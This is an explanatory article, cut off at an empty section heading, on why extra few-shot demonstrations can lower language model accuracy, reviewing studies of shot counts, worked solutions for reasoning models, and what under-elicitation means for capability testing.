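# Why extra demonstrations can degrade model answers, and what that means for capability elicitation

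## Examples in a prompt and tests of what a model can do

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. In few-shot prompting, the user places a few solved examples before the real question, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested this method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

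Brown and colleagues noted that larger numbers of examples were "usually but not always better". Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) reported in *Calibrate Before Use* that adding a single example lowered GPT-3's average accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9% on DBPedia, a test of classifying texts into 14 topics.

### Demonstrations, shots and in-context learning

A demonstration is a solved example in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. The question that the model must then answer is the query, and the number of demonstrations is the shot count. Suppose a shop wants a model to route complaints to the right department. With zero shots, the prompt holds only an instruction and the query:

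```
Name the department that should handle the complaint.

Complaint: My parcel came two weeks late.
Department:
```

With one shot, a solved complaint comes first:

```
Name the department that should handle the complaint.

Complaint: You charged my card twice.
Department: billing

Complaint: My parcel came two weeks late.
Department:
```

With three shots:

```
Name the department that should handle the complaint.

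Complaint: You charged my card twice.
Department: billing

Complaint: The courier left my order at the wrong house.
Department: delivery

Complaint: My refund has not reached my bank.
Department: billing

Complaint: My parcel came two weeks late.
Department:
```

The correct answer in the shop's answer key is "delivery". The zero-shot prompt doesn't indicate what the departments are called, so "Shipping" and "Customer service" are both sensible replies, but a program that scores by exact match marks both wrong. The one-shot prompt shows that the answer should be a single lower-case word, but the only such word it offers is "billing". Only the three-shot prompt includes "delivery" as an option.

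GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, usually enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Prompts with dozens of demonstrations or more are now called many-shot.

In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by the content of the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers change the weights by training the model further on thousands of examples. Despite the name, no one had established in 2020 that in-context learning involves learning a new task, and Brown and colleagues left open whether a model does this or recognises a task from its training. If it mostly recognises tasks, a few demonstrations may be enough to identify the task, and further ones may add little beyond their side effects.

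A demonstration can also contain reasoning. For example, a question might ask how many rolls remain when a bakery fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20. A bare demonstration gives only the answer, 16. A worked solution also shows that 3 times 12 is 36 and that 36 minus 20 is 16. Reasoning written out before the final answer is called a chain of thought. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert recounts that scores in mathematics and reasoning jumped when evaluators put such steps into their examples, and that the instruction "Let's think step by step" soon had roughly the same effect without any examples.

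Developers later built reasoning models, which they train, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs), to write long reasoning before answering. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science to the extra computing that models use for such intermediate steps. A worked solution in the prompt therefore gives a reasoning model something it already produces unprompted, possibly in a different style from its own.

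### Why evaluators began to use examples, and why most stopped

Evaluators adopted few-shot prompts because the models of the time could hardly take a test without them. A base model, which has had only its initial training on text, continues whatever it receives, so it may follow a bare exam question with another exam question. Lambert says base models are normally given 3 to 8 or more demonstrations. Five became the convention for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

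LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that exactly one more word should follow, so a base model also gives probability to longer endings that make sense but are marked wrong. To show the model that the answer was a single word, Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as sentences with a blank, followed by the missing word, and put several solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 86.4% with these examples and 76.2% with none. With only one example it scored 72.5%, and they suggested that models need several examples to recognise the blank-filling pattern. The zero-shot prompts did not use the blank, however, so the number of examples was not the only difference. The same few-shot format that helped the largest model lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%.

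Even people can find it hard to understand a task from an instruction alone. Brown and colleagues give the example of a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, which does not specify the table's columns or contents. They call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in such cases.

Instruction training removed much of the need for examples in prompts. Developers began to train models further on instructions paired with good responses, and then on human judgements of which responses were better. The resulting models answered questions directly. Testing practice changed slowly. Lambert recalls that the tests for Tülu 3, an open model from the summer of 2024, still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts. He says that by early 2025 everyone was using zero-shot prompts, and that few-shot prompts for instruction-trained models are now very rare. OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public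 library of test code, describes few-shot prompts as "carryovers from evaluating base models" and favours a simple instruction with chain of thought, on the grounds that this is closer to how people use the models. Its results table still includes one three-shot test, the reading test DROP.

Some of the apparent benefit of examples came from scoring errors rather than improved ability. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* that common scoring scripts for GSM8K took the last number in a response as the answer. Without examples, models often put the answer in a special box notation, as instructed, and the script failed to extract it correctly. Demonstrations led models to use a format the script could handle. With a corrected script, recent models scored higher zero-shot than few-shot. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from worked examples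 under corrected scoring, so the practice made sense for the models in use when it developed.

### What one added example changes

An extra demonstration changes several features of the prompt at once, so it can lower accuracy even though it adds information about the task. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) separates four things that demonstrations supply: the pairing of each input with its correct answer, the kind of text used as input, the set of possible answers, and the overall format. A slightly different list is more useful for explaining harm, because some of what an example adds to the prompt was never meant as information.

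1. Information about the task. Each solved case is evidence about the rule that connects questions to answers. The complaint about a missing refund, for instance, tells the model that this shop sends refunds to billing. How much models use such evidence is another matter. When Min and colleagues replaced the correct answers in demonstrations with random ones, accuracy in most of their 12 models dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points.

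2. Information about the format. Examples fix the permitted answers, their length and spelling, and the point at which the response should stop. One or two examples may settle most of this, after which another adds little.

3. The mix of answers shown. The three-shot prompt above contains "billing" twice and "delivery" once, and "billing" comes last. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 leaned towards answers that were frequent in the prompt and towards those near its end. With the same four film-review examples in a different order, accuracy in judging whether a review was positive could go from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

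4. Text that can be copied. Every demonstration puts another ready-made answer in front of the model. In a test of factual recall with four demonstrations, 50.2% of the answers that Zhao and colleagues collected from a GPT-3 model repeated one of the four answers in the prompt. A repeat was correct for only 24.7% of the questions.

5. Prompt length. More examples mean more text between the start of the prompt and the query. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports experiments on five models in which performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the models could retrieve everything relevant from it. Three one-line complaints are unlikely to matter much in this respect. Dozens of worked solutions might.

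A curve of accuracy against shot count shows only the net effect of all five features. Accuracy can fall even while the model is extracting useful information from each new example, if copying or length lowers accuracy more than the information raises it. It can also stay flat because a gain and a loss cancel. Finding the cause of a decline takes experiments that vary some of these features while holding others constant.

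### Capability elicitation and scores that are too low

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools, settings or training so that a test shows what a model can do. Under-elicitation occurs when a model scores below its ability because the test set-up did not bring that ability out. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on running and testing such models, gives an extreme example. With the same prompts and scoring rule, the same model scored 0.08% on a mathematics test when responses were limited to eight tokens and 93.18% when the limit was 1,024. The difference arose because the shorter limit cut off almost every response before the answer.

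Smaller distortions are harder to spot than the 0.08% score, which nobody would take as a finding about mathematical ability. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates the length of hacking task at which the leading models succeed 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was roughly 2 hours when each attempt could use 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours when it could use 50 million. The 2-hour estimate looks believable by itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally, from tests of up to 12 models, that a low score may reflect the set-up rather than the model.

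For most purposes, a score that is too low is a nuisance. For dangerous abilities it can be worse than no score, since a developer or a government may release a model, or leave it without safeguards, on the strength of it. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* puts the concern in terms of other people's skill: without serious elicitation, testers may underestimate what "skilled or malicious users" could get out of a model. Those users differ in how well they can prompt, in how much they know about the subject, and in how much computing they can afford, and AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to estimate what each kind of user could achieve. Its techniques include better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several responses, and having copies of a model criticise each other. (The same document introduces a checklist for running such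 experiments.)

The possible error is large. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute (the total computation used to train a model) would. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gives figures of the same order and explains how to compute them. For a model trained with compute C and then improved, for example by a better prompt, C′ is the estimated training compute that would have produced an equally good model without the improvement. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain.

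Few-shot prompting is one of the improvements on their list. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and some examples in its prompt beat the 175-billion-parameter version without any. Both models were trained on the same amount of text, so training compute is proportional to model size, and the examples helped at least as much as increasing that compute about 26-fold (175/6.7). On two other tests, the gain was equivalent to about a 2-fold increase. These numbers come from published results for base models, which needed examples most, so they are a poor guide to what examples do for an instruction-trained model today.

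One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot requires some confidence that no prompt within reach of a determined user would succeed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes the related point that the absence of an ability is hard to establish when performance depends on how the user asks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target for elicitation at the score that a "motivated bad actor" could reach with comparable effort, but concedes that there is no clear stopping point because some further improvement is always possible. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them.

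Evaluators add demonstrations to a prompt to bring out an ability, and with base models this often worked. But where each added example lowers accuracy, demonstrations cause the under-elicitation they were meant to fix, and an evaluator who runs only the few-shot version cannot detect the problem.

The harm might come from any of the five changes listed above, or from something closer to what psychologists call interference, where similar items disrupt each other's recall, or cue competition, where one predictive signal reduces learning about another. When a model scores badly with examples in its prompt, it is also unclear how much of the failure is due to the model and how much to the examples.

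## Experiments that vary only the number of examples

The most direct way to test whether extra demonstrations hurt is to vary only their number, keeping the model, instruction and test questions the same. GPT-3's small prompt limit restricted how many demonstrations such experiments could include, but some later models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2024), Agarwal, Singh and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 1.5 Pro far longer prompts than earlier models could take. They reported that many-shot prompts beat few-shot prompts on a range of tasks, including eight from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. They also found that demonstrations worked better when they included model-written reasoning that had reached the correct answer. By 2025, researchers usually expected accuracy to improve or level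 off as examples were added.

### Four shapes in one experiment

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, challenged that expectation with a task from software engineering. A requirement is a sentence about a planned program. It can be functional (users can reset their password) or non-functional (the page loads within two seconds), and the model has to say which. They tested seven instruction-trained models with 0 to 160 examples and scored them by weighted F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On PURE, a dataset with 6,118 labelled sentences, the curves took four different shapes. (The figure before "B" in a model's name is its number of parameters in billions.)

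| Shape of the curve | Models on PURE |
|---|---|
| Steady gain | Mistral-7B |
| Rise, then plateau | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Peak at about 5 to 20 examples, then slow decline | GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B |
| Decline from the first examples | LLaMA-3.2-3B |

Tang and colleagues call the decline "over-prompting". They suggest that a model may need about 8 billion parameters to make good use of many examples, but size doesn't predict well which models decline. Mistral-7B kept improving, while the much larger GPT-4o peaked early and declined.

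Adding examples can also affect the same model differently on different tasks. When the models sorted requirements into 12 categories instead of two, the scores of both LLaMA models and Gemma-3-4B fell sharply. The two GPT models showed no significant drop, and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 examples. The measured effect can also depend on the metric. Mistral-7B's weighted F1, which gives common categories more influence, stayed steady, but its macro F1, which counts every category equally, rose and fell.

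With more than 20 examples on PROMISE, a smaller set of requirements, LLaMA-3.2-3B either labelled every requirement functional or guessed at random. On the 12-category task, it often assigned several categories to a single requirement. These errors look more like a failure to follow the answer format, or a collapse onto one answer, than a gradual loss of understanding.

Tang and colleagues also relabelled PROMISE to follow a newer version of the international standard that defines the categories. All seven models then reached their best performance with fewer examples than before. They attribute this to the new labels agreeing better with what the models learned in training, which leaves less to learn from the examples. That is plausible, but the relabelling also cut the categories from 12 to 9, which makes the task easier to specify.

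For each question, the researchers picked the examples whose wording was closest to it, using TF-IDF, a measure that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. The fifth example is therefore a closer match than the hundredth, so adding examples makes the prompt longer and also lowers how closely its examples match the question on average.

Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, found that the way examples are chosen can determine whether accuracy levels off. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on TREC, a task of sorting questions into 50 types. Accuracy hardly changed beyond 50 examples when they chose the closest matches to each test question, whereas with random examples it was still rising at 200, the largest number they tried. Weaker matches can explain why a curve flattens, but they don't by themselves explain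 why it falls, because a merely useless example should leave accuracy unchanged.

### Tasks that keep gaining

Some of the clearest gains from demonstrations come from a puzzle that models can hardly solve without them. The puzzle is based on a four-by-four grid with a different fruit on each square. The model never sees the grid. It gets a list of 48 to 80 fruits that records a walk from square to neighbouring square, then a few pairs of fruits that illustrate a move of two squares to the right. It must then make the same move from another fruit. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), each demonstration is a complete solved puzzle of this kind, with the fruits rearranged.

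Matsutani and colleagues gave three Qwen3 base models 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations, on five kinds of grid with 300 puzzles each. Demonstrations improved accuracy for every model on every grid, with smaller gains at higher counts. The researchers took as the model's answer whichever fruit on the grid it gave the highest probability, so the improvement did not come from learning the answer format. Copying is also an unlikely explanation when the fruits change places in every demonstration. The researchers accept that shortcuts, such as ruling out some candidates, account for part of the gain.

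They also report rising scores on three kinds of practical task: solving ARC-AGI visual puzzles, choosing actions on websites, and producing legal moves in the board game Othello. Fully correct ARC-AGI solutions were rare, so they counted correct cells in the answer grid. Copying the input grid would score 51.4% on the first version of the test, so a model can gain from examples there without working out the rule.

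More ordinary tasks can also gain from extra examples. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 4 to 128 examples on nine datasets, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. On the five open-ended datasets, where the model has to write a command or translate a sentence into a formal notation, performance tended to improve consistently up to 128 examples. Results were less regular on the other four, where the model chooses among fixed answers. On MNLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was the best of the models with 4 examples and the worst with 128.

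Zhang and colleagues extended their test of Qwen2.5-72B to 1,024 examples on the four largest datasets. The table gives the average score over five random sets of examples, with the standard deviation between sets. The last column is a rough estimate of the examples' total length, which is the average length of an example multiplied by 1,024.

| Task | 128 examples | 1,024 examples | Tokens at 1,024 |
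|---|---|---|---|
| SMCalFlow: turn a calendar request into a program | 38.2% ± 1.4 | 52.7% ± 0.4 | 55,000 |
| Break: split a question into formal steps | 36.7% ± 0.6 | 42.1% ± 0.3 | 63,000 |
| MNLI: judge whether a statement follows | 61.6% ± 1.1 | 55.1% ± 1.8 | 44,000 |
| HellaSwag: choose the sensible ending of a scene | 86.6% ± 0.3 | 77.6% ± 1.8 | 81,000 |

Prompt length alone doesn't separate the tasks that gained from those that lost. MNLI had the shortest prompts and declined, while Break improved with prompts almost half as long again. Nor can badly formatted answers explain the losses, since the researchers allowed the models to produce only the permitted options on MNLI and HellaSwag. (The size of the MNLI drop is uncertain. The paper's main results give 58.2% for what appears to be the same 128-example setting, which would cut the fall from 6.5 points to about 3.)

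What the tasks require may matter more. The calendar programs in SMCalFlow use specialised notation, with names such as "FindEventWrapperWithDefaults" that a model is unlikely to guess, and a new example may well contain notation that the earlier ones did not. HellaSwag mostly requires common sense, which the model already has, so after the first few examples it has little left to learn and any harm from the extra text lowers its score. Zhang and colleagues offer the related explanation that open-ended tasks have longer answers, which contain more to learn from and leave more room for improvement.

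### Peaks, plateaus and early dips

Performance on tabular classification also peaks at a modest number of examples. In this task, a program rewrites a row of a table as sentences, and the model uses them to predict something, such as whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. In *Summarize-Exemplify-Reflect* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-7B's average F1 score over nine datasets rose up to 16 examples and then gradually declined with all four prompting methods tested.

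Yuan and colleagues suggest that too many examples make the model fit those examples at the expense of new cases. The decline was milder for methods that also put general rules in the prompt, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly. They had only 32 labelled rows, so the decline can cover at most the range from 16 to 32 examples. Mistral-7B is also the model that kept improving on PURE.

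The evidence that extra examples hurt performance in algebra is weaker. In *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning*, Fioravanti, Zavatteri and colleagues (2026) asked models to simplify expressions in which addition comes before multiplication, so that 3 + 2 × 4 equals 20. They tested two Gemini and two DeepSeek models on five sets of 200 expressions. They write that performance levels off at around 10 examples and in most cases declines beyond 50. But they give the range of their experiments as 0 to 50, and their tables compare only 0 and 10, so no published scores support the claim about larger numbers.

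With ten examples, the effect depends strongly on which examples are chosen. On one of the medium-difficulty sets, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 35.0% with no examples, 48.3% with ten random ones, and 52.5% with ten from a set of simpler expressions. On the hardest set, ten random examples made no real difference (14.5% without them and 13.7% with them).

Some models get worse as soon as the prompt includes any examples. LLaMA-3.2-3B did so on PURE, and in the algebra study DeepSeek's reasoning model dropped from 95.5% to 80.5% on the easiest expressions with ten random examples, in a single run. Other dips are temporary. On LAMBADA, one example hurt GPT-3's performance but several improved it, a pattern that at least one mathematical model of in-context learning predicts. Researchers who start at 4 or 8 examples cannot detect such a dip, and those who stop at one will mistake it for a lasting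 decline.

### Many-shot prompts on mathematics tests

Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, set out to make many-shot prompting cheaper. Their idea was to have a model condense a large set of examples into a page of advice, the cheat sheet, and to use that with just two examples. To test it they needed tasks on which many examples help, so they first reran the reasoning tests from the DeepMind paper. On the academic ones they found no such benefit with GPT-4.1, and they then tried Gemini 1.5 Pro-002, the closest available successor to the version that DeepMind had used. Their scores for the Gemini model were:

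| Test | Test questions | 8 examples | All examples | Cheat sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 86.3% | 82.3% (400 examples) | 88.0% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 500 | 94.5% | 95.1% (400 examples) | 94.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 57.1% | 56.7% (250 examples) | 60.4% |

Scores fell noticeably only on MATH500, where Gemini dropped from 86.3% to 82.3%. Honda and colleagues attribute part of the loss on academic tests to formatting, because longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format, but they observed this in GPT-4.1, not Gemini. They don't say how many of the lost points came from format errors, so it is unclear how much mathematical accuracy changed.

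The model did better on MATH500 with the cheat sheet, which condenses the same 400 examples, than with the full set. If that difference is real, it suggests that the information in the examples did not cause the decline in performance.

Their overall explanation is that strong models already know how to do this kind of mathematics and science, so a few examples are enough. BBH depends more on patterns specific to each task. On eight BBH tasks, GPT-4.1's average rose from 87.1% with 8 examples to 91.0% with 100 or 150. But the researchers measured this gain only on the tasks where many examples had beaten 8 by more than one point in a preliminary run. This favours tasks where many examples did better by chance in that run, so 3.9 points probably overstates the typical benefit, and it doesn't measure the effect on the BBH tasks they left out.

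### One example against three

*Direct Behavior Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the steepest drop over a small range. Going from one example to three lowered accuracy from 83% to 64% on questions about a table of penguins, and from 84% to 66% on date calculations. Each test had 100 questions, so the losses are 19 and 18 questions, too many to explain by chance in the choice of questions. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to "attention dispersion", arguing that small models handle longer prompts badly.

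The single example was heavily optimized, though. The model first drafts several plans for solving the task and tries them out on 50 practice questions, and the method keeps worked solutions that gave correct answers. A search then rewrites these solutions over up to 50 rounds, for instance by merging steps, splitting them or dropping the least useful one. It scores each version mainly by how many practice questions the model gets right with it. The best-scoring version becomes the example in the final prompt.

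The researchers built the three-example prompt differently, using three correctly solved samples that they selected according to how the single example had performed. They describe no search for the best combination of three, so the comparison changes both the number of examples and the amount of optimisation behind them.

Another result in the same paper suggests that optimisation matters a great deal. With ordinary hand-written worked examples, LLaMA3-8B scored 62% on the penguin questions and 59% on the dates. The model in the one-against-three comparison is unnamed, but its single-example scores are identical to those of LLaMA3-8B. The three-example prompt did slightly better than a normal prompt, and the optimised example did far better than either. The two extra examples may have weakened the effect of a very good one, but it is equally possible that three ordinary examples gave an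 ordinary result. A fair test would search equally hard for good sets of three, or compare many random single examples with many random sets of three.

### How to tell a real decline from noise

The number of questions that a drop of 2 percentage points represents depends on the size of the test. It is 2 questions on the MATH500 test above, 4 in each set of algebra expressions, 6 on each grid of the fruit puzzle, and 200 on MNLI, where Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 questions.

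Test questions are a sample of those the researchers might have asked, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a model with true accuracy p on a test of n questions. At 86.3% accuracy on 100 questions, it is 3.4 points. If the 8-shot and 400-shot scores on MATH500 came from two separate sets of 100 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, and chance alone could easily produce the observed drop of 4 points.

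Normally, however, both prompts face the same questions, and a paired test makes use of that. It sets aside the questions that the model gets right with both prompts or wrong with both, since they cannot show which prompt is better. What remains are the questions that changed. Suppose a longer prompt costs a model 2 points on a 1,000-question test, from 85% to 83%. This can happen in very different ways:

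- The model loses 30 questions and gains 10. If the extra examples had no effect, each changed question would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would then occur about once in 450 experiments.
- The model loses 110 questions and gains 90. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in about 18% of experiments.

The net loss is 20 questions in both cases, so a test that compares only the two totals cannot distinguish them. McNemar's test can, but it needs the result for each question, which papers seldom report. For MATH500, even this test would not make the finding statistically significant in any single run. If the 400-shot prompt had lost four questions and gained none, a result that one-sided would still occur by chance one time in eight.

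The choice of examples is a second source of noise, and adding test questions does not reduce it. With 128 examples, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 61.6% on MNLI when the sets were random, and scored 77.3% with a set that Zhang and colleagues had selected by their own method. A researcher who happened to use a good set at 128 examples and an average one at 1,024 would find a large decline and could wrongly attribute it to the number of examples. Using 10,000 test questions would only make that conclusion look more certain.

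Drawing several random sets of examples at each shot count shows how much the scores vary between sets. It also helps to build each larger set by adding to the smaller one, as Honda and colleagues did, so that a longer prompt contains everything the shorter one did. The sets can't differ when a prompt includes every available example. Their 400-shot prompts on MATH500 did, so repeated runs could vary only the order.

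By these standards, the drop on HellaSwag is the best-supported decline among the ordinary tasks here. The test used 10,000 questions and five random sets of examples at each shot count. The drop was 8.9 points, more than ten times the standard error estimated from the variation between sets. However, the result covers only one model and two shot counts.

A peak in measured accuracy needs an additional check because it can arise by chance. Tang and colleagues tried eight different numbers of examples. Even if a model's true accuracy were the same at all eight, one measured score would be the highest, and the scores with more examples would be lower. Researchers can avoid mistaking this for a real decline by locating the peak on half of the questions and measuring the decline on the other half.

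## Experiments with worked solutions and reasoning models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. According to *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek tested its models without examples because it was concerned that such models are sensitive to prompts and that the worked examples in standard tests might lower their scores.

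Those examples may do harm because researchers wrote them for weaker models. A typical worked solution for GSM8K is a few lines long, whereas R1 may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A short example could lead a reasoning model to think less carefully than it would without one. If so, better examples should remove the harm.

### What developers advise

Developers disagree about whether to give reasoning models examples. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, written for o3 and o4-mini, recommends: "Try zero shot first, then few shot if needed". It suggests a few examples when the output requirements are complex, and warns that the examples must match the instructions closely. It also advises against telling these models to think step by step, because they already do.

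Google is more positive about few-shot examples. According to Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples*, they make prompts "more reliable and effective", as long as clear instructions accompany them. *Appendix 03*, an independent analysis of Google's Gemini guide, quotes the guide as recommending that users "always include few-shot examples".

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers current models such as Claude Fable 5.2, recommends a few well-chosen examples to "improve accuracy and consistency". It also recommends worked examples for reasoning, because they influence how Claude thinks through similar problems. Each should give a problem, the method and the expected answer. But Anthropic prefers a general instruction, such as to think thoroughly, over a step-by-step plan written by a person, because the model's own reasoning is often better. An earlier Anthropic guide went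 further and stated that "More examples = better performance".

Some of the disagreement arises because examples serve different purposes. All three companies recommend them for controlling the format of a response, which an instruction may describe poorly. This doesn't show whether they also help a model solve hard problems, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes accuracy figures with its advice.

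Newer documents rely less on examples, at least for some uses. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* offers ready-made instructions for writing, coding and finishing long tasks, but doesn't advise adding worked examples. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) drops the rule of showing models how to use their tools by example, on the grounds that this "constrains them to a certain exploration space". That advice is about software tools, not worked solutions. Anthropic also cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in its coding product without a measurable loss on its coding tests. It removed rules and repeated instructions as well as examples, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

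### Long solutions from R1 as examples

Wang and colleagues tested whether better examples remove the harm. They drew demonstrations from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of about 114,000 questions on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with long solutions by R1. For each test question, they used a search program to find the most similar questions in the collection and put these in the prompt with their solutions.

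The experiments covered three Qwen3 models and two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. An unfamiliar style of reasoning can't explain a decline in those last two. The tests were AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond, the 198 graduate-level science questions also used in the many-shot experiments.

Every model did worse with examples on both tests, and worse still as the number of examples grew:

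| Test | Drop with one example | Drop with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | about 6% to 16% | up to 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | 1% to 5% | 4% to 8% |

Wang and colleagues don't specify whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the original score, and the difference is large on AIME. If they are percentage points, a model solved about 2 to 5 fewer of the 30 problems with one example, and up to 10 or 11 fewer with three. If they are shares of the original score, the losses are much smaller. The 7B model solved 42% of the problems without examples, or between 12 and 13, so a 6% to 16% drop is one or two problems and a 35% drop is four or five.

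A single comparison on 30 problems is weak evidence, because at 42% accuracy the standard error is about 9 points. The researchers averaged their main results over five runs, but that doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few problems. The effect went in the same direction across five models and two tests, which is more convincing than any one score. However, the models don't amount to five independent experiments, because they all faced the same questions with examples from the same collection.

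Some models may also have done worse because the long examples left too little room for their answers. The R1 solutions for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens of reasoning, so three of them take up more than 18,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues set a maximum context length of 32,000 tokens. Such a limit normally covers both the prompt and the response, which would leave less than 14,000 tokens to solve a competition problem, and sometimes far less, since the longest solution alone ran to 13,813 tokens. Consistent with this explanation, scores dropped less on GPQA, where the reasoning in each example averaged 2,994 tokens. The researchers don't report how many responses hit the limit.

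### Copied steps and missed methods

Wang and colleagues looked at individual responses and described two kinds of failure, one of which is copying. In one case, the model was given an AIME problem about the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved example in its prompt also used the digits 1 to 8, but the task was to find two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. The example's solution split the digits into two groups that each summed to about 18. The model split the digits of the new problem in the same way and concluded that the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions both add up to 18.

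The researchers attribute this to the shared phrase "digits 1–8", which led the model to treat a different problem as the same one. They object that the model ignored the requirements for divisibility by 22: an even last digit, and a difference between the two sums that is a multiple of 11.

The copied conclusion is nevertheless correct. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, and the only possible multiples of 11 are 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would need sums of 29 and 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so both sums must be 18. The model left out the argument for this step and the condition on the last digit. A solution that stopped at equal sums would count 4,608 numbers, twice the correct 2,304. The case is good evidence that the model took a step from the example without justifying it, but that step wasn't the mistake.

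The other failure is to miss a useful method in the example. In another AIME problem, eight people choose seats in a row of 16 chairs, and nobody may have a neighbour on both sides, so two chairs in a row may be occupied but not three. The solution in the example listed the pairs that its own rule forbade, such as A next to B and B next to C. Wang and colleagues argue that the model should have used the same technique, listing the neighbouring chairs and working out which patterns the new rule forbids. Instead, the model assumed that no two people could sit next to each other, which leaves only 9 possible sets of chairs instead of the correct 2,907.

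This could just as well be copying, because the example also forbade adjacent pairs. One of their physics cases separates the two failures better. The example used three steps to calculate how far an unstable particle travels: find its lifetime at rest, lengthen that lifetime to account for its speed, and multiply by the speed. The new question needed the same three steps, so copying the procedure would have given the right answer, but the model skipped the second step and got a distance that was too short.

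These cases make both failures plausible, but Wang and colleagues don't count how often either occurs. A model can also misread a seating rule or skip a step without any examples in its prompt. (Whether copying counts as interference in the psychological sense depends on what memory experiments mean by the term, which a later section takes up.)

### Removing the examples before the answer

To find where the harm arises, Wang and colleagues split a response into two stages. The model first writes its reasoning z and then its final answer y. For a question x and a set of demonstrations D, the probability of a particular response is

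p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D).

D appears in both factors on the right, so the examples can affect the reasoning and can also directly affect the answer after the reasoning is complete. To remove D from the second factor, the researchers had the model write its reasoning with one example in the prompt, then deleted the example and had the model write the answer from the question and its reasoning alone.

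With Qwen3-1.7B and the 7B model trained on R1's output, the two-step method scored higher on both tests than the ordinary prompt with one example, but lower than the prompt without examples. Some of the harm therefore seems to arise while the model writes its answer, and the rest probably comes from worse reasoning.

A longer version of the repair did beat the zero-shot score. The model compares the example with the new question, notes which ideas might carry over, and then solves the question without seeing the example's solution. This raised the 7B model's AIME score from 42.0% to 48.0%, and further rounds of checking and revision raised it to 51.3%.

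Wang and colleagues present this as a way to make examples helpful, but the method also uses more computing. They compared it with a simple alternative that uses no examples, in which the model answers the same question several times and its most frequent answer is chosen. The 7B model scored 46.7% with three attempts and 52.0% with 32. The gain from the longer repair may come more from the additional computing than from the examples.

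### One prompt design, three different effects

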